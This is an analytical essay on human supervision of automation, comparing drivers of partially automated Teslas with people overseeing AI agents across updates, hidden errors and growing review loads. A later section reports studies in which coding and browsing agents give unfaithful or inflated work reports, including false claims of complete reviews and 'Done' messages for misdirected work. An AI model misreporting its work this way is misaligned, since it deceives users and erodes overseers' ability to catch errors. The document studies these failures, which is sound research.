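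Mitroff, quoted by the association, points out that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, a user of an AI agent may see mistakes every day, and so feel well prepared, but see a command that deletes the wrong database only once in several years.

The formula also counts misses per action, so it doesn't reflect that people tend to use a better system more. If the user whose catch rate fell from 50% to 5% gives the improved agent ten times as much work, she misses 95 failures in 100,000 actions, where she used to miss 50 in 10,000. The agent has done far more useful work, but the total harm may have risen too.

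Failures also differ in how serious they are and how easy they are to notice. Developers are likely to fix the common and obvious ones first, leaving those that are harder to spot, including defects in finished work that give no warning. Supervisors could then catch a smaller share of failures even if they paid as much attention as before.

The supervisor also contributes less to safety as the system improves. In every 20,000 actions, she stops 100 failures with the old system, where she catches 50% of them, but only one with the new system, where she catches 5%. Nearly all of the safety now comes from the system, but she may still be held responsible for what it does.

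### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2026

Recent versions of Tesla's FSD raise the same concern on the road. AMCI Testing, a company that evaluates cars, drove the system for more than 1,000 miles in fair weather. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the evaluators found great improvements in how the car handled and kept its position. It still made mistakes in choosing routes and lanes, and the driver sometimes had to take over unexpectedly.

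Guy Mangiamele, a director at AMCI Testing, called the progress "a double-edged sword" because smooth driving can lull people into supervising less closely while the system still makes errors. The company describes this as confirmation bias, in which drivers assume the car will keep driving well because it has driven well recently. It warns that they may then fail to react when a sudden error leaves them only a split second.

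This is the evaluators' judgement, and Cannon reports no measurements of drivers' attention or of how many errors they caught. Tesla drivers similarly told interviewers that they relaxed with Autopilot and stayed alert with the error-prone FSD Beta. By the 3/*n* rule, though, even 1,000 miles without a serious failure would be compatible with one about every 330 miles. This run also included no rain or fog.

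To tell whether better software has reduced missed failures, researchers would need to know how often each successive version fails and what share of those failures drivers catch. Takeover counts don't provide either rate, because takeovers could fall if the car makes fewer errors or if drivers notice fewer of them. Many unnoticed errors also end without a crash and are never reported.

The errors that remain common may also prepare drivers for the wrong failures. A driver whose car often picks the wrong lane has a reason to keep watching, but she may learn to watch specifically for bad lane choices. If drivers' expectations are as narrow as those in Becker and colleagues' letter searches, that practice would help her less when the car fails to brake.

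## What happens to trust when the software is updated?

A supervisor may have spent months learning a version of the software that is no longer in use. Carmakers send new driving software to cars over the internet, and the company behind an agent can replace the model on its own servers. After an update, the supervisor still watches the same junctions or rereads the same parts of the code, but some of these habits fit only the old version, and she often can't tell which ones.

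Updates also shorten the record a driver can reason from. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trips without a failure put the upper bound on a car's failure rate at 1%. If the car gets new software every four weeks, a driver who makes ten trips a week completes only 40 on each version, and 40 trips without a failure put the bound at about 7%. Most of the car's behaviour will carry over from one version to the next, so earlier trips still count for something, but the driver can't tell how much without knowing what changed.

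### What drivers find out about an update

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update, so cars that people already owned gained the ability to steer themselves. The following spring, Murat Dikmen of the University of Waterloo surveyed Tesla owners. Of the 109 who answered a question about that update, 79% had read the release notes and 74% had used online forums, while only 7% had asked a company representative. Dikmen recruited through forums and social media, so forum use is probably lower among owners in general. Still, 62% of Autopilot users in the survey reported at least one unexpected behaviour. Most of these incidents involved trouble detecting the lane, and sometimes the car tried to cross towards oncoming traffic.

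Release notes mostly describe what the company meant to improve. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5*, a copy of the notes for one Tesla update, lists better handling of objects that lean into the car's path and better tracking of the driver's eyes. Tesla also wrote that it had "unified the model" behind FSD, its remote parking feature and its Robotaxi. That change could alter the car's behaviour in many situations, but a driver can't tell which ones from this description. To decide where to keep watching, she would need to know what might have got worse.

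Publicity can also raise trust before anyone has driven the new version. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has cited an August 2025 public statement by Tesla or its representatives that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention". NHTSA considered the statement consistent with its concern that Tesla encourages drivers to rely too much on a Level 2 system.

### How drivers adjust

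Mica Endsley's notes on her six months of driving a Tesla Model S, published in 2017, are the longest early record of one person learning to use such a car. Nordhoff and colleagues cite her study as evidence that partial automation can increase a driver's awareness of the situation, but also as an example of mode confusion, where the driver loses track of which functions are on. Endsley is an expert on these problems, so an ordinary owner might have had more trouble. We also can't tell from one driver's diary whether her experience changed because she learned more about the car or because the car itself changed.

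The Volvo trial couldn't isolate the effects of its two updates either. Each driver used only one version, so nobody had to unlearn habits from an earlier one. The dealer's paperwork gave little detail about the first update, so Reagan and colleagues relied partly on a researcher's test drive to learn what had changed.

*Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (Kim, 2024) looked more directly at how people understand a changed driver-assistance system. Drivers found the new system easier to understand where its features matched the old one, and harder where the two were inconsistent. Trying a system that warned of collisions or intervened to prevent them made people more confident but didn't improve their understanding, while trying one that assisted with driving improved their understanding but not necessarily their confidence. A short drive after an update could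 therefore leave drivers feeling better informed than they are, especially about functions that act only in emergencies.

Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed an FSD user, a software engineer with more than three years' experience, who described having to "restart" their trust after each update by learning again what the car could and couldn't do. The engineer thought FSD was a much better driver than they were, but was still cautious about new versions. The researchers stopped recruiting at 17 people partly because updates meant that later interviewees would have been describing different software.

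Owners don't always agree on whether a new version is better. *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)*, an article on the enthusiasts' website Tesla Oracle, describes mixed reactions to a release that consisted mostly of bug fixes. Some owners reported improvements, while others said FSD now did worse in places where it used to do well. Both groups could be right, since they drive on different roads. Some may have mistaken an unlucky week for a change in the software. To find out, researchers would have to question and film the same drivers before and after an update. Published studies that do this across FSD versions are hard to find.

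### A more accurate partner and a worse team

In the clearest experiment on updates, which did not involve cars or agents, people received recommendations from an AI system and decided whether to follow them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe this work in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and by following it she makes mistakes that she would not have made before. *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a Microsoft post by members of the team, criticizes the usual way of updating such models for ignoring what people have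 learned to trust.

The team tested this with a web game. Paid online workers sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI partner called Marvin. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so players could not get better at the task itself and could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for instance on objects that were both blue and square. For each object, a player either accepted Marvin's advice or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Players earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 for accepting bad advice.

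Marvin started at 80% accuracy. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised this to 85%. One group got a version that erred on the same kinds of objects as before. A second got a compatible version, which erred only on some of the objects that Marvin had got wrong, such as small blue squares. The third got an incompatible version, which made new errors.

Compatible updates improved teams' performance. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to relearn where it made errors. Their results dropped at first, then levelled off once players had learned the new errors.

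The figures below show how large the loss can be. They are calculated from the game's payments, not taken from the players' results. The last row assumes the extreme case, where all of Marvin's new errors fall on objects for which the player had learned to trust Marvin's advice.

| Player | Cents per object at 80% accuracy | Cents per object at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 0 | 1.0 |
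| Always knows where Marvin errs | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Knows the old errors and expects no others | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The last player still works out the answer herself for the 20% of objects on which she used to distrust Marvin, and accepts his advice on the other 80%. She gains 4 cents on 65% of all objects and loses 16 cents on 15%, for an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. For now, she earns less than a player who never learned anything about Marvin.

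The game made relearning easier than it would be in most jobs. Players found out after every round whether they had been right, and simple visible features marked Marvin's errors. But the researchers made sure that players had no background knowledge to help them recognise bad advice, as a doctor's knowledge of medicine may help her.

### Ten known failures and three new ones

The same thing can happen to someone who supervises an agent. Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 types of task, all equally common. The old version fails on ten of them. She knows all ten and checks that work, so no errors get through. The new version fails on only five, but the old version handled three of those correctly. She still checks only the original ten, so errors on those three types now get through.

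Over 1,000 tasks, the agent now makes 50 errors instead of 100, but she misses 30 of them, whereas she missed none before. She also spends time on 80 checks she no longer needs. If she judged the new version only by the 100 tasks she checks, it would look excellent, because the errors in those tasks fell from 100 to 20.

Someone who knew less about the old version could benefit from the same update. If a user knows a share *k* of the old failure types, she misses 10 × (1 − *k*) of them before the update. Afterwards she misses the three new types plus, on average, 2 × (1 − *k*) of the two old types that remain. She misses more after the update only when *k* is above 0.625. A user who knew seven of the ten old types would be worse off, one who knew six would be slightly better off, and one who knew none would miss half as many as before.

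Long use of an AI agent may teach people little about where it fails. If so, most updates that reduce errors overall will help users, even if they introduce a few new errors. The people with the most to lose from an update are those who use an agent for the same narrow job every day, such as filing expenses, and have learned well where it fails.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what worked. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

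C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right).

In the developer's example, the old version handled 90 types correctly and the new one still handles 87 of them, so C is 87/90, or about 97%. But C doesn't show whether she has stopped checking the three types that the new version gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a stricter test for an individual user. An update is locally compatible if the new version is still right in every case where the user trusted the old one and it was right.

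The team then simulated updates on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacement was better overall every time, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old model had got right. The lowest figure came from one type of model that predicted hospital deaths. Companies may rarely retrain a product on 25 times as much data, so ordinary updates could be less disruptive. Still, the standard training objective takes no account of the earlier version, so it does not favour keeping what that version got right.

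The team proposes changing the training objective. Standard training minimises a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The new objective is *L* + λ*D*, where *D* is the same loss computed only on cases the old version got right. A larger λ penalises new errors on those cases more heavily. Up to a point, this increased compatibility with the old version without a significant loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could make the model less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by adapting the update to each user. In one test, the "users" were household categories such as "wife" and "own-child", and one method improved the trade-off by 72% for one category but worsened it by 21% for another.

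Calculating *C* requires cases with known right answers, which open-ended work often lacks. Agent developers could use a rougher version by rerunning tasks that the old agent completed successfully and publishing the share that the new one also completes. Users would learn more about what they could lose in an update from that share than from a higher average benchmark score.

### When an agent changes without an announcement

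Users may not know that an agent has changed. The company can alter the model, its hidden instructions or the tools it uses, while the product keeps its name and looks the same on screen. The company can also change a default, as Anthropic did with its permission prompts in August 2026.

Sometimes the behaviour changes without the company intending it. In August 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse. In September, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which attributed the problems to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to wrongly configured servers. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and a user who had reached a faulty server was likely to be sent back to it. One developer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, and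 at first the company found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of tasks, independently of one another, and a user gives it ten tasks a day. Even if the agent doesn't change, she will see three or more failures on about 7% of days, or roughly once every three working weeks. Among 10,000 such users, about 700 will have a day that bad on any given date. If the failure rate doubles, the share rises to about 32%. The company can see that increase if it counts failures reliably, but one bad day gives a single user only weak evidence that the agent has changed. She may suspect a change when there was none, or blame her own instructions when the agent has become less reliable.

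### Carrying trust over, starting again or losing it

The easiest response to an update is to trust the software as before, and a user who doesn't know about the update can't do anything else. If the new version is compatible, the only harm is some unnecessary checks. If it isn't, the developer in the example lets three types of error through until one of them causes visible trouble. Anthropic's data loosely fit this response, since the longest runs of Claude Code lengthened smoothly across model releases. But an average over many users would also look smooth if some became more cautious after a release while others relaxed.

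The FSD user who restarts trust after every update takes the opposite approach. This protects against new failures, but doing it thoroughly takes a long time. To be 95% sure that a type of task fails less than 5% of the time, the developer needs about 60 checks without a failure. At a minute each, that is an hour per type, or 90 hours for the 90 types she used to trust. Few people will do that after one update, let alone every month.

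She can reduce the work by saving old tasks with known good results and running the new version on them in a spare copy of the project. If the failures are consistent, one saved task for each of the 90 trusted types will expose all three new failures. Testing 30 types picked at random gives her a 71% chance of finding at least one. The saved tasks have to resemble her current work, though, and they won't reveal occasional failures.

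Trust can also fall sharply after a regression, when an update makes the system worse at something it used to do well. A user who has lost a day's work to a new failure may start checking all 100 types of task, though only five of them fail, or may stop using the agent altogether. If the company then fixes the fault, her trust may stay too low. In Beggiato and colleagues' simulator experiment, trust rose among drivers who had read about the system's problems beforehand, but fell and did not recover among those who had to discover them for themselves. The experiment used a cruise-control system whose faults did not change, so it only suggests that prompt explanations would help after an agent regresses. Complaints about Claude in 2025 show that users were unhappy, but not how much each of them had trusted it before or whether they later went back to their old habits.

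When companies release a new version to some users before others, they could measure this by comparing how often the two groups check the agent's work. If people carry their trust over, the two groups will check equally often. If they start again, those with the new version will check more at first, then gradually less as they get to know it. After a regression, the company would also need to keep measuring after fixing the fault. If users still checked more than before on work the agent could again do well, that would be a sign of lost trust.

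## What difference does it make that agents' errors are harder to see?

Anyone watching the road sees at once when a partially automated car drifts out of its lane. But an AI agent's finished work can look correct even if the agent has put a wrong formula into a spreadsheet, misread a web page or written a function that fails only on leap days. The error may surface weeks later, when a customer disputes a bill, or never.

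People correct their trust in a system mainly when they notice its errors. A driver whose car drifts at some roadworks will trust it less at the next ones. A user who overlooks an agent's wrong formula counts the task as a success, so her trust goes up when it should have gone down. After months of this, she may be very confident in the agent without any good evidence that it is reliable.

### A record with the failures missing

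If an agent fails on a share *p* of its tasks and the user notices a share *v* of those failures, she sees a failure rate of only *pv*. Among the tasks that seem fine to her, the share that failed is *p*(1 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *pv*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent fails on 4% of tasks and every failure is obvious, so its user sees one failure in 25 tasks. A second agent fails on 10% of tasks, but only one in five of its failures is obvious. Its user sees one failure in 50 tasks, and about 8% of the work she thinks is correct is wrong. Someone who tried both would prefer the second agent, even though it fails two and a half times as often. For the same reason, an update that replaced obvious errors with hidden ones would feel like an improvement.

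Late feedback also causes problems. If the second agent's user gives it ten tasks a day and hidden errors take six weeks to surface, she will have 300 finished tasks, about 24 of them with hidden errors, before she hears of the first one. By then the company may have replaced the model, in which case she is learning about an agent she no longer uses. She may also be unable to tell whether the agent made the mistake or she introduced it when she later edited the file. The players in Bansal and colleagues' sorting game had an easier task because they got feedback after every round.

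A driver who watches the road can see most of her car's mistakes, but a user can look directly at an agent's work and see no sign of a mistake. This difference is one of degree. Nobody notices some of a car's failures, such as following a lorry too closely for an hour without incident, or not detecting a stopped vehicle that happens to move off in time. Drivers also miss rare failures that are in plain view. And some agent errors are obvious, because the program crashes, a test fails or the booking site rejects the form.

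### Thirty-six programmers, six tasks each

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. Its results cover 36 people with at least basic Python skills, who each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it contained a blatant error, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect and passed the check. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, but were warned in the instructions that it covered only basic functions.

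In one task, for example, the agent wrote a function to add up members' charges, but it didn't subtract refunds, as it should have. A participant could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal it.

The tasks came in two rounds of three, each with one task of each kind. This is how far participants got with the silent defects:

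| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Almost everyone made some extra effort, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants only did something general, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. By contrast, they readily identified the faulty code when it failed the automatic check.

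Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, which is feedback that users of agents usually lack. Afterwards, the share of defects fixed nearly doubled. Participants didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. The feedback may have caused the gain, but practice could also explain it, since every group received feedback. Some participants had also become suspicious. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Few people expect traps in their daily work, so the second-round figure may overstate the share of defects people would fix in ordinary use.

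The first-round figure may also be too high for everyday work, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and people miss more faults when faults are rare. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. That participant might have been more careful with real customers' bills.

### Confident either way

Participants missed the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their mistakes hardly changed their confidence. Across all tasks with a silent defect, caught or missed, it averaged 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Confidence didn't follow the difficulty of the defect either. Participants caught 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a timetable task, where the agent's code merged back-to-back classes, and their average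 confidence was above 4 in both.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, possibly because they were reading and thinking, so measuring supervision by logged activity would have scored their successful attempts lower.

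Programming skill predicted success at resolving the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That would make sense if users had mostly missed past silent errors and so had little to learn from. But 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

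### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. The experiment suggests that such alertness is brief. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came between the two, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%).

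The 1 in 11 figure comes from six people, and it would have been 27% if they had caught two more defects. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 41%, and 12 in 24 with a rate from 29% to 71%. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and survived an adjustment for how hard each task was. But across the whole experiment, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (38.9%) as after one (40%). The researchers call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

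If the effect is real, visible failures will do little to help users catch silent ones. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks fail visibly and another 5% contain a silent defect, in random order. In 1,000 tasks, only two or three of the 50 silent defects will come directly after a visible failure. A user who was perfectly alert for one task after every visible failure would still have to find the other 47 or so with her usual level of attention. The Tesla drivers who stayed alert with FSD Beta kept seeing their car make mistakes, but users of an agent whose remaining errors are mostly silent would get few such reminders.

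### What agents write about their own work

A car may display the lane lines and vehicles it has detected, and the driver can compare these with the road in front of her. A coding agent, unlike a car, typically ends a task with a fluent written account of what it changed and tested. If the user was doing something else during the task, that account may be all she knows about the work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports from real coding sessions with the agents' own records. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. This is a strict standard, and some of these claims will have been true or harmless. The team also examined 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them, and 69% overstated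 how well the task had gone.

Agents that overstate their results have often done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work somewhere other than where the user had asked. In another, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every instruction it should have run. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded work by the agent. That is little effort, but the figures cover only the claims that users noticed.

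Reports also leave a great deal out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' final reports in a large collection of coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are reasonable, since few people want to read about every file the agent opened. However, the reports were no more or less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a user couldn't treat an incomplete report as a warning. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. A user who remembers the plan may therefore find the report reassuring when she should be asking questions. Both teams used the same collection of sessions, so both sets of results may reflect its peculiarities.

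The same problem appears in an office-type task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief and, in four other scenarios, on reviewing mathematical proofs or code. The researchers checked the agents' logs to see whether they had read at least one distinctive line from every file they were supposed to cover. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not. Of those incomplete runs, 53% ended with a false claim of a full review, 27% left the gap unmentioned, and only 20% admitted it.

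Readers of these reports could put little trust in an agent's claim to have reviewed everything. At most 47% of those claims were true, and that assumes every agent that had opened all the files said so. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review demanding, so agents are probably more honest about simpler jobs. But better models may not solve the problem, because within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more open about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

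Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who reads only the final message can't tell whether the agent completed a review or just convincingly claimed it did. They didn't test this explanation. Mitchell and colleagues have a similar worry about training on the approvals of tired supervisors.

Admissions of failure seem much more believable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on the result. The records did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. One agent reported that its web-research tool was validated and that all its citations worked, one round after an evaluation had found no matching citations. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A sample that small is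 compatible with up to 13% of such admissions being wrong, but the difference makes sense because an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure.

### Do clearer reports help people find errors?

People sometimes believe an agent's false reports. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. One participant, who was ordering pizza and side dishes, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart on the restaurant's website held two. In another task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

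The team then tried to design a better report. In a second study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps sounded reasonable. So for the final version, the researchers listed what a correct answer would require, marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve people compared this with the ordinary log. They found errors faster with the new version, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%.

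The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Those confidence averages rest on about 11 answers per version, and each person did different tasks with each version. A plausible reason for the result is that the researchers based the display on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it.

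*HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that relies less on the agent's account. It reopens the web pages behind an answer as the agent left them and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, an agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the reopened page showed the wrong location. Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with the tool and four with ordinary source links. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. When participants got the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. They also reported less effort with the tool. They got 46 of 56 answers right with it and 42 of 56 without it, a difference too small to show that they became better at finding errors.

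In both experiments, a better presentation saved people time but didn't clearly help them catch more mistakes. People could use the saved time to check more answers, or they could just feel surer of the ones they accept. Neither experiment had people do the same work without a report, so we can't tell whether the ordinary reports were better or worse than none.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished output, and call for more supervision while the agent is working. Users would then not have to rely on the final report, but watching a browsing agent is hard too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants followed an agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

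Even a perfect display of what an agent did would leave out what it failed to do. A user could spot a wrong city in a search box, but not a better source that the agent never opened. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study reported trusting the agent to search completely and being able to check only whether "certain facts" were right. Drivers have less of this problem because they can see a cyclist the car fails to brake for.

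## What difference does it make that agents' supervisors have more time?

At 65 mph, a driver who glances at her phone for two seconds travels about 58 metres without seeing the road. If the automation fails during that glance, she can't stop the traffic while she works out what happened. A developer whose agent makes a mistake can usually pause the agent, read what it did, run a test and restore the old files, so if she takes ten minutes to react, she often loses only that time.

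Slow reactions are therefore much less dangerous for an agent's supervisor than for a driver, provided she notices the mistake. But she loses much of this advantage if she has too little time to check all the work, if several agents run at once, or if an action can't be undone.

### How long drivers take to react

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a Level 2 system fails in a bend. The researchers first drove cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems along a winding country road. In tight curves the cars could cross into the oncoming lane, and the message telling the driver to take over the steering appeared only after the car had crossed the line. The researchers then reproduced this failure in a simulator with 32 people, none of whom kept the car in its lane.

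Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 34 to 51 metres. Accident investigators expect someone steering by hand to react to an urgent surprise in 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Part of the difference is the time it takes drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. In another test, the car braked for no reason and the driver had to override it by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so, although half of the participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

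Paula and colleagues also describe earlier experiments. In one, a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane, and drivers using partial automation took 1.27 seconds on average to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those driving manually. In another, drivers who had experience with a system and knew its limits could brake about as quickly as in manual driving. Long use may therefore help drivers react somewhat faster, if they learn the system's actual limits.

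Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac with the hands-free Super Cruise system on real motorways for a month. When the system asked them to take over, they took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel, and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. The car kept itself centred in the lane until they steered, so the delay was less dangerous than in the simulated bend.

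Takeover times vary much more with Level 3 systems, which let drivers do something else until the car alerts them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases. The average time per study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres. Some people take far longer than most, so a system designed around the average would give them too little time.

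Cars don't always give even the average driver enough warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane. A driver who relied on that alert would almost certainly have reacted too late. Cars with partial automation may not give an alert at all.

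Even in a car, more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when the request to take over comes far too early. Drivers may mistake such an early request for a false alarm. An agent's user has a similar problem when she doesn't have to look at the work that day.

### More code than people can read

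A reviewer can spend as long as she likes on one piece of code, but her hours each week are limited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company where developers started producing much more. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

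Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests opened by active developers rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Going by the median, a reviewer who tried to read her whole share in the same hours would have had less than a third as much time per line.

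The table converts the percentages that He and colleagues report into rough numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and the company relied increasingly on automated review to cover them. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Good code may need no comment, so silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers also took some extra time over AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, and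 drew about 9% more human comments, than unlabelled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers had been letting through much more bad code, the company might have had to undo more of it. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

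These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are little help in judging how well people reviewed. A steady merge rate could mean that the code stayed good or that reviewers became easier to satisfy. Developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubled to 8% but developers reverted only a quarter of them, the revert rate would still be 2%, while the share of changes whose faults stayed in the code would rise from 2% to 6%.

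Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look better, because today's reverts correct changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. If reverts typically came two months after the original change and output tripled steadily over a year, the rate would look about a sixth lower than it really was. Although the rate fell, reverts per developer rose, so people had more faulty changes to undo.

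A more comforting explanation is that the missing reviews had never caught much, so the code was no worse without them. The study can't rule this out either because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company could test this explanation by asking experienced reviewers to examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the increase, giving them plenty of time and not telling them which period each change came from.

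### One person, twenty agents

A driver supervises one car, but a developer can have one agent fix a bug, another write documentation and a third update the tests. The driving studies don't show how well she will supervise all three.

Some of the limits are arithmetic. Suppose it takes one minute to check five minutes of an agent's work. A user who does nothing else can keep up with five agents working continuously. With 20 agents, she can check only a quarter of their work. Pausing them gives her time to catch up, but she will fall behind again once they restart. Letting them run for longer between checks doesn't help if a longer run leaves more to read. She could run fewer agents, pause them for long periods or leave most of the work unread.

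She also has less chance to step in. If she spends a minute with each of the 20 agents in turn, each works unwatched for 19 minutes at a time. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, about ten actions per turn and a median turn of 45 seconds, suggest roughly one action every five seconds. At that rate, each agent could take around 230 actions before she looked at it again. Switching between tasks will also make stepping in harder, because she has to remember what each agent was supposed to do. In the flight simulator, too, people with several tasks became worse at noticing a failure.

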